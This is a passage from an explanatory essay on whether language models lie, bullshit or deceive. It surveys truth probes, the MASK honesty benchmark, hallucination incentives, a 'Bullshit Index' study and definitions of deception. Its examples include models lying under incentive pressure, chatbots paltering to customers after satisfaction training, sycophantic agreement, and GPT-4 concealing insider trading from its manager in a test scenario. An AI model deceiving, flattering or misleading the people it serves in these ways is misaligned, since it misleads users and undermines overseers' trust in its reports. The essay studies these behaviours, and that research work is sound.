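
where *p* is the probability that the statement is true, *w* is a list of weights, *w·x* is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Finally, the researchers test the probe on statements that they left out of its training.

Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.5. A statement with activations (2, 1) gets a total of 2 and a probability of 88 per cent. One with activations (−1, 1) gets a total of −2.5 and a probability of about 8 per cent. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements whose activations lie further along it get higher probabilities.

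Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on labelled statements in 2023, in a paper whose title claimed that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying". Collin Burns and colleagues had already proposed a way to do without the labels in 2022. They gave a model each statement in a true version and a false version, without telling the probe which was which, and looked for a direction that made this quantity small:

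*(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²*.

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the probabilities the probe gives to the two versions. The first term is small if they add up to 1. The second is small if one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from giving everything 50 per cent.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025, first circulated in 2023). Probes trained on plain statements did badly when the test statements contained "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that consistency can't identify truth by itself, because other properties also reverse when a statement is negated. If most people would say that lightning never strikes twice, most people would deny that it does. A probe for what people usually say could therefore do as well on Burns and colleagues' formula as a probe for truth.

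Levinstein and Herrmann left open the possibility that models have beliefs. They rejected the argument that a system trained to predict text can't keep track of what is true, since doing so may be a good way to predict text. Whether a particular model tracks truth is an empirical question.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, answered part of this criticism using sets of very simple statements. Probes trained on one set often worked on others, especially if the training data included statements together with their opposites. Marks and Tegmark could also make a model treat false statements as true, or true ones as false, by altering its activations along the direction they had found. Unlike a successful probe alone, this is evidence that the model uses that direction.

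### What the newer probes found

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested models against all four conditions by probing individual attention heads, the units that carry out the attention mechanism, as well as the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer. Large models did well on accuracy. They also met the condition of use, because pushing their activations along the direction the probe had found reliably changed what they did. On uniformity, probes trained on diverse data found directions that were consistent across subjects. The results for coherence were only moderate.

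*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found little exact coherence, and treats coherence as a matter of degree. That seems reasonable, because people's beliefs don't obey the laws of probability exactly either. But incoherence makes accusations of lying harder to support. If a model's internal state assigns 70 per cent probability to both a statement and its denial, neither clearly contradicts what the model takes to be true.

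Mendozza and Søgaard claim only that their results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by what it does. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

Probes can also track a conflict inside a model while it is producing an answer. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3 70B and Google's Gemma-3 27B prompts with two competing answers. For example, one prompt said the BBC claims that New York is France's capital, then asked which city the capital is. The models reasoned in writing before answering. The researchers copied activations from this reasoning into a separate run of the same model, in place of "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about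 x". If the model then wrote about Paris, that counted as a point for Paris. The share of points across layers and positions measured how strongly each answer was present.

The prompts changed the balance between Paris and New York, and the balance predicted the final answer. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues amplified one of the two, the model gave that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task. So these states do drive behaviour. It is less clear that they are beliefs, because a person who firmly rejects the BBC's supposed claim also has New York in mind. Averaging over the whole reasoning reduces the effect of passing mentions, but the measure still can't show whether the model takes the dominant answer to be true. Some prompts also told the model to treat the user's word as authoritative, and in those cases "New York" might only show that the model was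 following instructions.

### One number behind sixteen answers

An interpretationist doesn't need to look inside the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single hidden number could predict many of a model's answers about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. Models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

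For each case, they put 16 separate questions to the model. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or whether to accept a bet at given odds. They assumed that the model had one degree of belief, *z*, about each case, and that its chance of answering yes to a decision question followed the rule

*logit(P(yes)) = α + β × logit(z)*,

where *logit(p)* is the natural logarithm of *p/(1 − p)* and *β* is positive. Each question has its own *α* and *β*, but these are the same for every patient. Suppose that *β* is 3 and *α* is 4.16 for the question about testing. If *z* is 10 per cent, the model recommends a test about 8 per cent of the time. If *z* is 20 per cent, it does so half the time, and if *z* is 30 per cent, about 83 per cent of the time.

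Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

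The strongest models also made largely the same decisions whether Smolin and Wilder presented a choice as a bet, a probability threshold or a matter of costs. Weaker models were often more reluctant when the choice was a bet. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) warns against basing claims about a model's beliefs on a single verbal report. But for the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study, one stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

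On Dennett's view, this is good evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least about such cases. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept the predictions and still refuse to call the hidden number a belief. The evidence is also limited on the question of lying, because the models had no obvious reason to say anything they took to be false. Even in Werewolf, a game about deception, they judged the transcript from the position of a player who wasn't the werewolf.

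### The MASK benchmark

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to measure what happens when a model has a reason to deny what it believes. It compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers without pressure. Most earlier tests of "honesty" checked whether a model's answers were true, so a model could improve its score just by learning more facts.

The full set has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a fact that researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. To find out what the model believes, Ren and colleagues ask it neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no questions they add two indirect questions. If the answers don't agree, they record that the model has no belief. They also give the model a prompt with an incentive to answer falsely, for example by asking it to write publicity for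 someone who would benefit. Another language model then identifies the answer in each reply, and a program compares these answers.

The poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 per cent, according to the benchmark. Suppose that a government press office wants the model to write that it was not above 5 per cent, while a charity raising money wants it to write that it was. Four combinations are possible:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
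|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5%, despite the press office | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5%, to suit the press office | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5%, despite the charity | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5%, to suit the charity | No | No |

"Accurate" here describes the neutral answer, not the model's final one. So the model counts as lying when it gives the charity the figure the charity wants, even though that figure is true. This agrees with the traditional definition of a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false. A test that checked only whether statements were true would miss this lie and wrongly flag an honest mistake.

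Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and in March 2025 reported lying rates for ten of the best known, ranging from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5 per cent. None of the models was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, because many replies were evasive or the model had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but less honest (−0.60).

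These models have since been replaced, so the scores describe the technology of early 2025. They also don't measure how often a chatbot lies in ordinary use, because people wrote the prompts to produce lies. The automatic scoring is imperfect too. It matched Ren and colleagues' own labels on 86.4 per cent of the 150 examples they labelled by hand.

Smith and colleagues found that MASK's scoring can also miss falsehoods. In one example, a visitor asked a church's chatbot whether the staff knew of any rodents there. The chatbot admitted that they did, but invented the reassuring detail that the animals stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK counted this answer as honest because the chatbot had told the truth about the one fact being scored.

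MASK's definition of a lie includes an intention to make someone believe the false statement, but its scoring doesn't check for that intention. Ren and colleagues rely on the scenarios to make it plausible. The rates are therefore best read as how often a model's answers under pressure contradict its neutral ones. To call those contradictions lies, we also have to assume that the model still held the belief behind its neutral answer when it wrote the pressured one.

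### When the prompt changes the belief

Smith and colleagues' main objection is that this assumption can be false. A prompt may change what a model takes to be true, in which case the second answer is sincere even though it contradicts the first.

Their evidence comes from telling Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. They put ordinary-looking instructions in the system prompt, such as "You are a helpful AI assistant", followed by the false name and maker. Gemini then described itself as Qwen. Telling it "You can stop roleplaying now" and asking about itself didn't normally change this, though it should have if Gemini had merely been playing along. It called itself Gemini again only after extensive questioning with convincing evidence, or after contrived prompts like those people use to bypass a model's safeguards.

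To check whether Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, Smith and colleagues changed the instruction to "Pretend you are Qwen". The same follow-up then easily brought Gemini back to its usual identity, as it did when they assigned it an obviously fictional character. Obedience alone doesn't explain the difference, since Gemini had an instruction to follow in each case. Smith and colleagues conclude that a plausible enough prompt can really change the model's belief about what it is.

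This conclusion is reasonable for Gemini's identity, but identity may be a special case. A model has little evidence about which company's product it is running in, and companies routinely use system prompts to tell it. It has much more evidence about poverty rates from its training text. Ren and colleagues also left out prompts that claim "new evidence" for the false answer, since these could persuade the model.

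When Smith and colleagues tried the same follow-up on MASK's scenarios, Gemini almost always dropped its assigned character. Most of the models they asked also judged the MASK prompts much less plausible than system prompts from real products. So in MASK, the more likely problem is that a model treats the scenario as fiction, which would make its false statement part of a role. Ren and colleagues got a similar result. They removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been true, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. This suggests that the original answer was usually still available, though a model's reports about itself need to be checked separately.

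Research on models that correct themselves also supports the objection. Yang (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found that models take back a wrong answer only when their internal state marked it as wrong while they were producing it. Altering that state changed how often they took answers back, so it influenced their behaviour. But the state often disagreed with what the same model answered when asked a plain factual question. A model can therefore get a fact right when asked directly, then get it wrong elsewhere without its internal state marking the answer as wrong. If that happened in a MASK scenario, the benchmark would record an error as a lie.

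Smolin and Wilder's results suggest how this can happen even without a misleading prompt. They had two models reason about a case several times and, after each piece of reasoning, asked repeatedly for a probability. About half the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning the model had happened to write. If beliefs belong partly to a particular conversation, comparing answers from two conversations is a little like comparing the testimony of identical twins. The twins will usually agree because they have the same background, but a contradiction between them doesn't by itself mean that one is lying.

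### Telling a lie from a change of mind

The easiest test is to ask the model afterwards, but the follow-up question is a new prompt, so it could restore a belief that the earlier prompt had changed. A model that is keeping up a lie may also repeat it when asked.

A more informative test is to ask for something that depends on the fact without stating it. Suppose the press office also asks the model, in the same conversation, to estimate how many families will need help with food, for a private budget that must be correct. A liar would still use the true poverty rate for the budget. If the model's estimate also assumed a rate below 5 per cent, that would suggest the prompt had changed its belief. Smith and colleagues think models that act through software tools may provide clearer evidence of this kind, because their actions can contradict what they say.

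Researchers could also vary the incentive while keeping the information the same. If the model writes "not above 5 per cent" for the press office and "above 5 per cent" for the charity, and neither prompt contains evidence about poverty, the difference is hard to explain as a change of belief. The test still wouldn't show whether the model was lying or playing a role.

Smolin and Wilder's method could combine these tests. Researchers would ask the model many different questions after the pressured prompt and estimate its degree of belief from the answers. If the same degree of belief as before still predicted every answer except the public statement, the statement would look like a lie. If all the answers had changed along with the statement, the prompt would probably have changed the belief.

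A probe might settle the matter more directly by reading the model's activations while it writes the false sentence. But the probe must track what the model takes to be true, not what is true in the story it is telling. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) shows why this is difficult. Steele and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models could complete a sentence about what Anna thinks with "blue" and one about the facts with "red". The researchers then copied small parts of the activations from one example to another to see what each part did.

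One part held the colour but did not mark it as Anna's belief or as reality. Replacing that part changed answers about the facts as much as answers about Anna. A different part, active where the model had to answer, selected which of the two colours to report. A probe that read only the first part might therefore find "blue" without showing whether it was Anna's belief or the real colour. The experiments used fairly small models and very simple stories, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the models believe anything. But the results show that a model can keep a character's view separate from the facts, so adopting a role needn't erase what it has learned.

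Nobody ran such tests on the conversation in which ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it was reading "every word". The relevant belief would be about whether the conversation contained the text of her essays. Someone with access to the system could have copied the conversation up to that point and asked, in several neutral ways, whether an essay had loaded. If the answer was consistently no, the claim to be reading would start to look like a lie, and if it was consistently yes, like an error. If the answers changed with the wording of the question, Ren and colleagues would say that the model had no belief on the matter, and its claim would be neither a lie nor a sincere mistake.

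## Error, indifference to truth and flattery

People can say something false without believing or disbelieving it. A student who has no idea when a battle took place may write "1645" in an exam because a blank would get no marks. She isn't lying, since for all she knows the date is right, but she isn't sincerely mistaken either, since she never believed it. Some of a chatbot's false statements may arise in much the same way.

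### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the comparison with exams to explain hallucination. They asked the AI model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation starts with pre-training. A network can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that, roughly,

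*share of false output ≥ 2 × share of sorting mistakes*,

where the sorting task contains equal numbers of true and false statements. The exact formula subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. One is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays. The other is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, which pre-training encourages. So a pre-trained model that can't sort true birthdays from false ones will also produce false birthdays.

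For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's share of false answers should be at least about as large as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. Similarly, if a birdwatcher has seen many of the species in her notebook only once, there are probably many others she hasn't seen yet.

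This result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes, and mistakes would make the problem worse. Hallucination is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer what it can from a database and a calculator, output "I don't know" for everything else, and never hallucinate. But it would be bad at predicting text, which is what pre-training rewards.

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests on which companies compete discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 30 per cent chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess is worth on average

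*0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3*,

and abstaining is worth 0. If a wrong answer costs three points, a guess is worth

*0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−3) = −1.8*,

so it is better to abstain.

Penalising false answers can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 30 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Under the usual rules, the model that always guesses will score 79 on average, with 21 false answers, and the one that abstains when unsure will score 70. With the three-point penalty for each false answer, the guesser's average falls to 16 and the other model's score stays at 70.

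Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for existing tests to include such penalties. Test designers could tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deduct *t/(1 − t)* points for a mistake. The penalty is 3 when *t* is 0.75, though the paper prints 2, and 9 when *t* is 0.9.

The calculation shows that most of these tests reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in ordinary conversations they cause. A company could accept a lower score and train its model to abstain instead of guessing. An examiner also knows that some answers are guesses, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday and gets "15 June" will naturally assume that the date came from a source.

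### The liar and the bullshitter

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk bullshit in his 1986 essay "On Bullshit". A liar has to keep track of the truth because he wants to lead his hearer away from it, whereas the bullshitter, Frankfurt writes, "pays no attention to it at all". Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his explanation that the bullshitter's motive is "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are".

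The philosopher Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells the residents of a town he is visiting that they make it a wonderful place. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true or whether they believe it, as long as they think he is sincere. The claim may even be true, but he conceals that he isn't trying to describe the town. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of truth than lying, because a liar treats the truth as something that matters.

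The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2024. They call a statement "hard" bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead people about what he is up to, as the politician does, and "soft" bullshit if he has no such intention. Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit runs roughly as follows:

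1. A statement is bullshit if whoever produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. Having no concern for the truth is enough to make a speaker indifferent to it.
3. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it has no concern for the truth.
4. If it does have intentions, they reflect its design, which aims at convincing text and not at accurate text.
5. So ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth either way, and its output is bullshit.

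On this view, even ChatGPT's true sentences are bullshit. Hicks and his colleagues are more tentative about whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. They argue that its function is to imitate a human speaker, and that training gave it this function much as breeding gives one to a dog. If such a function counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass for something with beliefs and aims, which would mislead people about what it is doing.

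The third premise is too broad, because it also applies to an automatic sign at a railway station. The sign has no intentions, but its "on time" isn't bullshit when it takes its information from the trains' actual positions. The fourth premise describes pre-training better than post-training. Engineers often train chatbots to give correct answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training has made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A reporter who checks her facts only to keep her job is still checking them, so this training matters even if accuracy is only a means of being convincing.

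Fisher agrees with Hicks and his colleagues that chatbots can bullshit, but finds a problem with their argument. If a chatbot has no mental states, it may not be able to say anything, in which case it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. The wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. She therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind and doesn't cover stories that users ask for. Under this definition, a language model bullshits when it responds to a request for facts with a sentence that could be true or false, without first assessing whether it is true.

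Fisher argues that, by this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about John Major, a former British prime minister, falling into a pond. It described him stepping too close to the edge and coming out soaked and smiling. In November it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher thought ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its possible answers.

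The second reply is better, but it isn't strong evidence that the model checked anything. Two conversations may differ by chance, and a model can write "there is no record" without checking, simply because it is a likely continuation. Fisher's definition depends on how a model produces a sentence, so readers can't tell from the sentence alone whether it is bullshit.

### An index of indifference

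Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, try to measure how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs. Their "Bullshit Index" uses two numbers for each of many statements. The first, *p*, is the probability that the model gives to the statement. They estimate it by asking the model a multiple-choice question and recording the probability of the first token of its answer. The second, *y*, is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. The index is

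*BI = 1 − |r|*, with *r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))*.

*μ₁* is the average of *p* for the statements that the model claims are true, and *μ₀* is the average for those it claims are false. The standard deviation, *σ*, measures how widely *p* varies, and *q* is the share of statements that the model claims are true. *r* is a correlation, which can range from −1 to 1.

Suppose a shop's chatbot assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four televisions having OLED screens. If it tells customers that only the first two do, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it reverses all four claims, *r* is −0.99, but the index is still 0.01. Liang and colleagues regard this as systematic lying, because the claims still depend closely on the beliefs. If it claims that only the first and last have OLED screens, the average probability is 0.5 both for the televisions it says have them and for those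 it says don't, so *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

Liang and colleagues compared two small Llama models, made by Meta, before and after training on feedback that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. In a simulated shop, customers could see only the prices, while the chatbot also had a list of each product's features. The customer wanted a particular feature. The researchers changed the chatbot's information about the cheapest product, so that the list marked the feature as present, marked it as absent or left it out. Another language model then classified what the chatbot claimed. The table gives the share of replies that claimed the product had the feature:

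| Chatbot's information | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 76.5% | 94.5% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 22.3% | 79.1% | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 18.8% | 70.9% | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285 after the training, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. A chatbot completely indifferent to the truth would claim the feature equally often whatever information it had. Both models moved much closer to this behaviour without fully reaching it.

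In one conversation, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, but the list gave no screen type for two of the three options. Before the training, the chatbot's reply included this fact and an offer to look for other televisions. After the training, the reply was that those two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which suggests that they have OLED screens without claiming it.

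Liang and colleagues also counted vague or empty language, claims without evidence, and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). All of these became more common in the shop after the training. Paltering also became more harmful, as its estimated effect on the value customers got from their choices went from −0.49 to −0.89, the worst of any form. Yet over 80 per cent of the replies now received the top satisfaction rating. Another language model made the counts, which are less reliable than the figures in the table because people who labelled a sample of replies agreed with one another only slightly more than chance.

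When Liang and colleagues told models such as GPT-4o-mini to write out their reasoning before answering, the models' replies contained more empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading with true statements). This result doesn't show how models since trained specifically to reason would behave.

### Can you be indifferent to what you know?

Liang and colleagues conclude that the feedback made the models less committed to reporting the facts, more than it confused them about the products. They base this on the models' multiple-choice answers, which didn't change in the same way as their claims to customers. As with other measures of belief, an answer to one prompt may not show what the model took to be true in another. But here the relevant fact was in the prompt, so a change of belief is less likely than for a fact the model had to recall from training.

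A model can represent a truth correctly and still be indifferent to it. A salesman might likewise say yes to nearly everyone who asks whether a television has an OLED screen, even when he has read the label and knows that it doesn't. His answer is then a lie on the traditional definition, because he says something he believes is false so that the customer will believe it. But he would have said yes whatever was on the label, so the truth made no difference to his answer.

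Fisher summarises Frankfurt's view as being that nobody can lie and bullshit at the same time. Later philosophers have offered counterexamples, and the salesman seems to be one, because he knows the truth but doesn't let it affect what he says. A model could be indifferent in the same way if it represented a feature as absent but still claimed it was present, just as often as it would if the feature were there.

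Such a model might not be bullshitting by Fisher's definition, because it has arguably assessed the claim and found it false. We can't settle this with the index, because a second salesman who never reads the labels and says yes to nearly everyone would also score close to 1, even though he is guessing and the first man is lying.

The two salesmen need different remedies. Hicks and his colleagues dislike the word "hallucination" partly because it suggests that a chatbot has misperceived something, so better information would fix the problem. The first salesman already has that information, and the second could benefit from it if he were willing to use it. In the simulated shop, when the trained models' own list marked a feature as absent, they still claimed it about 70 per cent of the time. A different reward might have changed those replies, but a better list would have made little difference.

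### How preference becomes flattery

The feedback in that experiment rewarded replies that pleased customers who did not yet know what they were buying. Ordinary preference training can have a similar effect, because raters often reward agreement. They may do this without wanting flattery, because they share the user's false belief or have no time to check it.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose that when a user holds a false belief, raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 60 per cent of the time. A common kind of reward model would learn a difference between the two scores of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Engineers then train the language model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the ideal result is

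*new odds = old odds × exp(score difference / β)*,

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the model used to agree with the false belief half the time, the old odds were 1. With a *β* of 0.1, the new odds are nearly 58, so the model agrees about 98 per cent of the time. Real training is messier than this invented example, but it too pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, and doesn't just reproduce the raters' 60 per cent.

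Feedback doesn't have to produce sycophancy, since raters who can recognise a false answer may reward a correction. Liang and colleagues propose simulating what happens after a conversation, then asking for feedback on it. A customer would judge the chatbot's advice after learning that the television had no OLED screen. They report that this greatly reduced the misleading behaviour that ordinary feedback had encouraged.

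Agreement with a user can have other causes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a chatbot telling someone that strong clinical evidence supports a food supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The user would see the same sentence whichever of three causes produced it. The model might have no good information and produce a plausible sentence. It might have information against the supplement but agree because training rewarded agreement. Or it might have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve. Only the last case would be strategic deception, because the model would be choosing its words for their effect on the user's beliefs.

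Shi and colleagues think most current sycophancy is probably a by-product of training, but they accept that a model could learn to agree with people in order to achieve some other goal. To tell which explanation applies, researchers would have to change the incentives or examine what happens inside the model, because more examples of agreement would fit either one.

### The lines that weren't in the essay

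Guinzburg asked ChatGPT a question that implied Madonna and Instagram were in her essay, and ChatGPT invented lines about both. Accepting a user's false premise is typical of sycophancy, while the invented quotations are hallucinations in the usual sense. Shi and colleagues list invented quotations and false claims to have tools among the misleading outputs that a model can produce without any goal.

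Calling the quotations a "hallucination" requires the fewest assumptions, because the term means only that the sentences are meaningful, plausible and false. Kalai and colleagues' explanation also assumes that the model was unsure and that training had rewarded guessing. Guinzburg's essays were not on any test, but a model that learned to answer test questions when it should have said "I can't tell" could do the same in conversations like hers. Calling the quotations a sincere mistake assumes that something in the system represented the lines as being in the essay, and there is no evidence of that.

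The quotations also fit Fisher's definition of bullshit if the text of the essay never reached the model. Guinzburg wanted a fact about what the essay contained, and the model would have had nothing to check the lines against. But when it claimed to be reading "every word", it could have had information about whether a page had loaded. If it represented the essay as missing and claimed to be reading it anyway, the claim could be a lie even if it was also indifferent to the truth, like the first salesman's yes.

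Someone with access to the system could test for indifference by rerunning the conversation many times with the essays loaded in only half the runs. If ChatGPT claimed to be reading the essays just as often when they were missing, the claim wouldn't depend on whether it had them. Likewise, if it called an essay "a stunning piece" as often without the text as with it, the praise wouldn't help Guinzburg choose what to send to an agent.

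## What counts as deception, and what the experiments show

A shop's chatbot that says yes to nearly every customer will mislead many of them, whether or not it aims to. Some researchers call this deception and others don't, because they define the word differently. The definition affects what an experiment has to show. It is much easier to show that a model's replies regularly leave people with false beliefs than that the model chose those replies because of the beliefs they would cause.

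### Three definitions

Traditionally, deceiving someone means intentionally giving them a false belief that you don't hold yourself. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* distinguishes this from misleading someone, which can be accidental. In its example, Jude hides the last chocolate bar in his room to make Jessica think there is none left in the house. He has deceived her without saying anything. If he had left the bar there and forgotten it, Jessica might have the same false belief, but he wouldn't have deceived her.

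In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) give a functional definition of deception that doesn't require intention: "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. An isolated mistake doesn't count, because it isn't systematic. Even without intentions, a chatbot that regularly praises essays it hasn't read could count if it learned to do so in training because raters liked praise.

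A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), adds that the belief must lead the other person to act in the deceiver's favour. The belief must also conflict with what the deceiver believes, though it may happen to be true. The survey aims to detect deception without assuming that models have mental states, but this second condition makes that harder because a researcher still has to work out what the model believes.

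Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception in 2023 that requires intention, but defines both intention and belief by how an agent behaves. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, illustrate it with a simple war game. Army *S* has a 90 per cent chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and its opponent *T* can't see which. *S* defends or retreats, and *T* then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if *S* is weak. *S* gets 2 points if *T* doesn't attack, and 1 more if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

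*T* does best to attack only when *S* retreats. A weak *S* therefore gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends, and *T* does not attack.

On this definition, *T* believes a statement *φ* (here, "*S* is strong") if *T* acts as it would after observing that *φ* was true, and would have acted differently after observing that *φ* was false. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision if *S* chose its policy to bring about that decision. If *T* were never going to attack, a weak *S* would get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for defending, so it would retreat, which shows that it was defending only to prevent the attack.

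*S* deceives *T* about *φ* if

*I(S, d) ∧ B(T, φ) ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬B(S, φ)*,

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", *I(S, d)* means that *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision *d*, and *B(T, φ)* means that *T* believes *φ*. In words, *S* causes *T*'s decision on purpose, *T* has a false belief, and *S* doesn't share that belief.

A program can check these conditions in a small game by working through every possible situation. Sahbane and colleagues used such a check to reject deceptive strategies during training, and their agent learned the best honest strategy in both games they tried. Nobody can list every situation a chatbot might face, but researchers can still use the definition to help decide what to vary.

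### The stick insect, the dog and the poker player

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson introduced in 1986 for research on animals. The lowest level is passive deception. For example, a stick insect's body fools predators, but the insect does nothing to cause this and can't prevent it.

Conditioned deception is a response to circumstances, but it doesn't require thinking about what others believe. Suppose a dog whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, then goes to play when its owner lets it out. The owner believed something false, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Smith and colleagues suggest that the same is probably true of a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. It has learned a response to a name, and it needn't be trying to make Alice believe anything.

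Complex deception, or strategic deception, is at the top of the scale. For example, a poker player bets heavily on a poor hand because she expects her opponent to think it is good and fold. She wouldn't bluff if she knew he had seen her cards.

The formal definition is easier to meet than it looks, because *S* only has to intend *T*'s decision, not *T*'s false belief. The dog's owner has a false belief that the dog doesn't share. If the dog would stop whining once the door was always open, then it was whining to make the owner decide to open it, and it meets every condition. Similarly, a model could learn which words earn a good rating without representing what the rater believes.

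Smith and colleagues suggest finding out which kind of deception the dog is using by watching how it responds when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining as before, it has probably just learned a habit.

In Language Log's *AI deception?*, the linguist Mark Liberman objects to a news article's claim that AI models are getting better at lying "on purpose". He points out that programs played poker for decades without anyone describing them in such human terms. He also quotes the primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who wrote that an animal can deceive others without attributing mental states to them, but that its behaviour becomes far more flexible once it recognises that others may hold beliefs different from its own. A poker program that bluffs on a fixed share of its weak hands lacks this flexibility, because it would go on bluffing against someone who could see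 its cards.

### A stock trader with an inside tip

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play an investment manager at a fictional firm. The prompts put it under pressure, for instance with an email from its manager saying the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter. Another employee then gave it an inside tip about a merger that would make a trade very profitable. Nobody told GPT-4 to lie, but in some runs it made the trade and then hid the tip from its manager. In one case, its written reasoning included "I can't admit to acting on insider information".

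Scheurer and colleagues said this proved that such behaviour can happen, but that a single scenario couldn't show how likely it was in practice. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute doubt that such scenarios reveal much about a model's own tendencies. They compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't tell us what he wants or how he will behave offstage.

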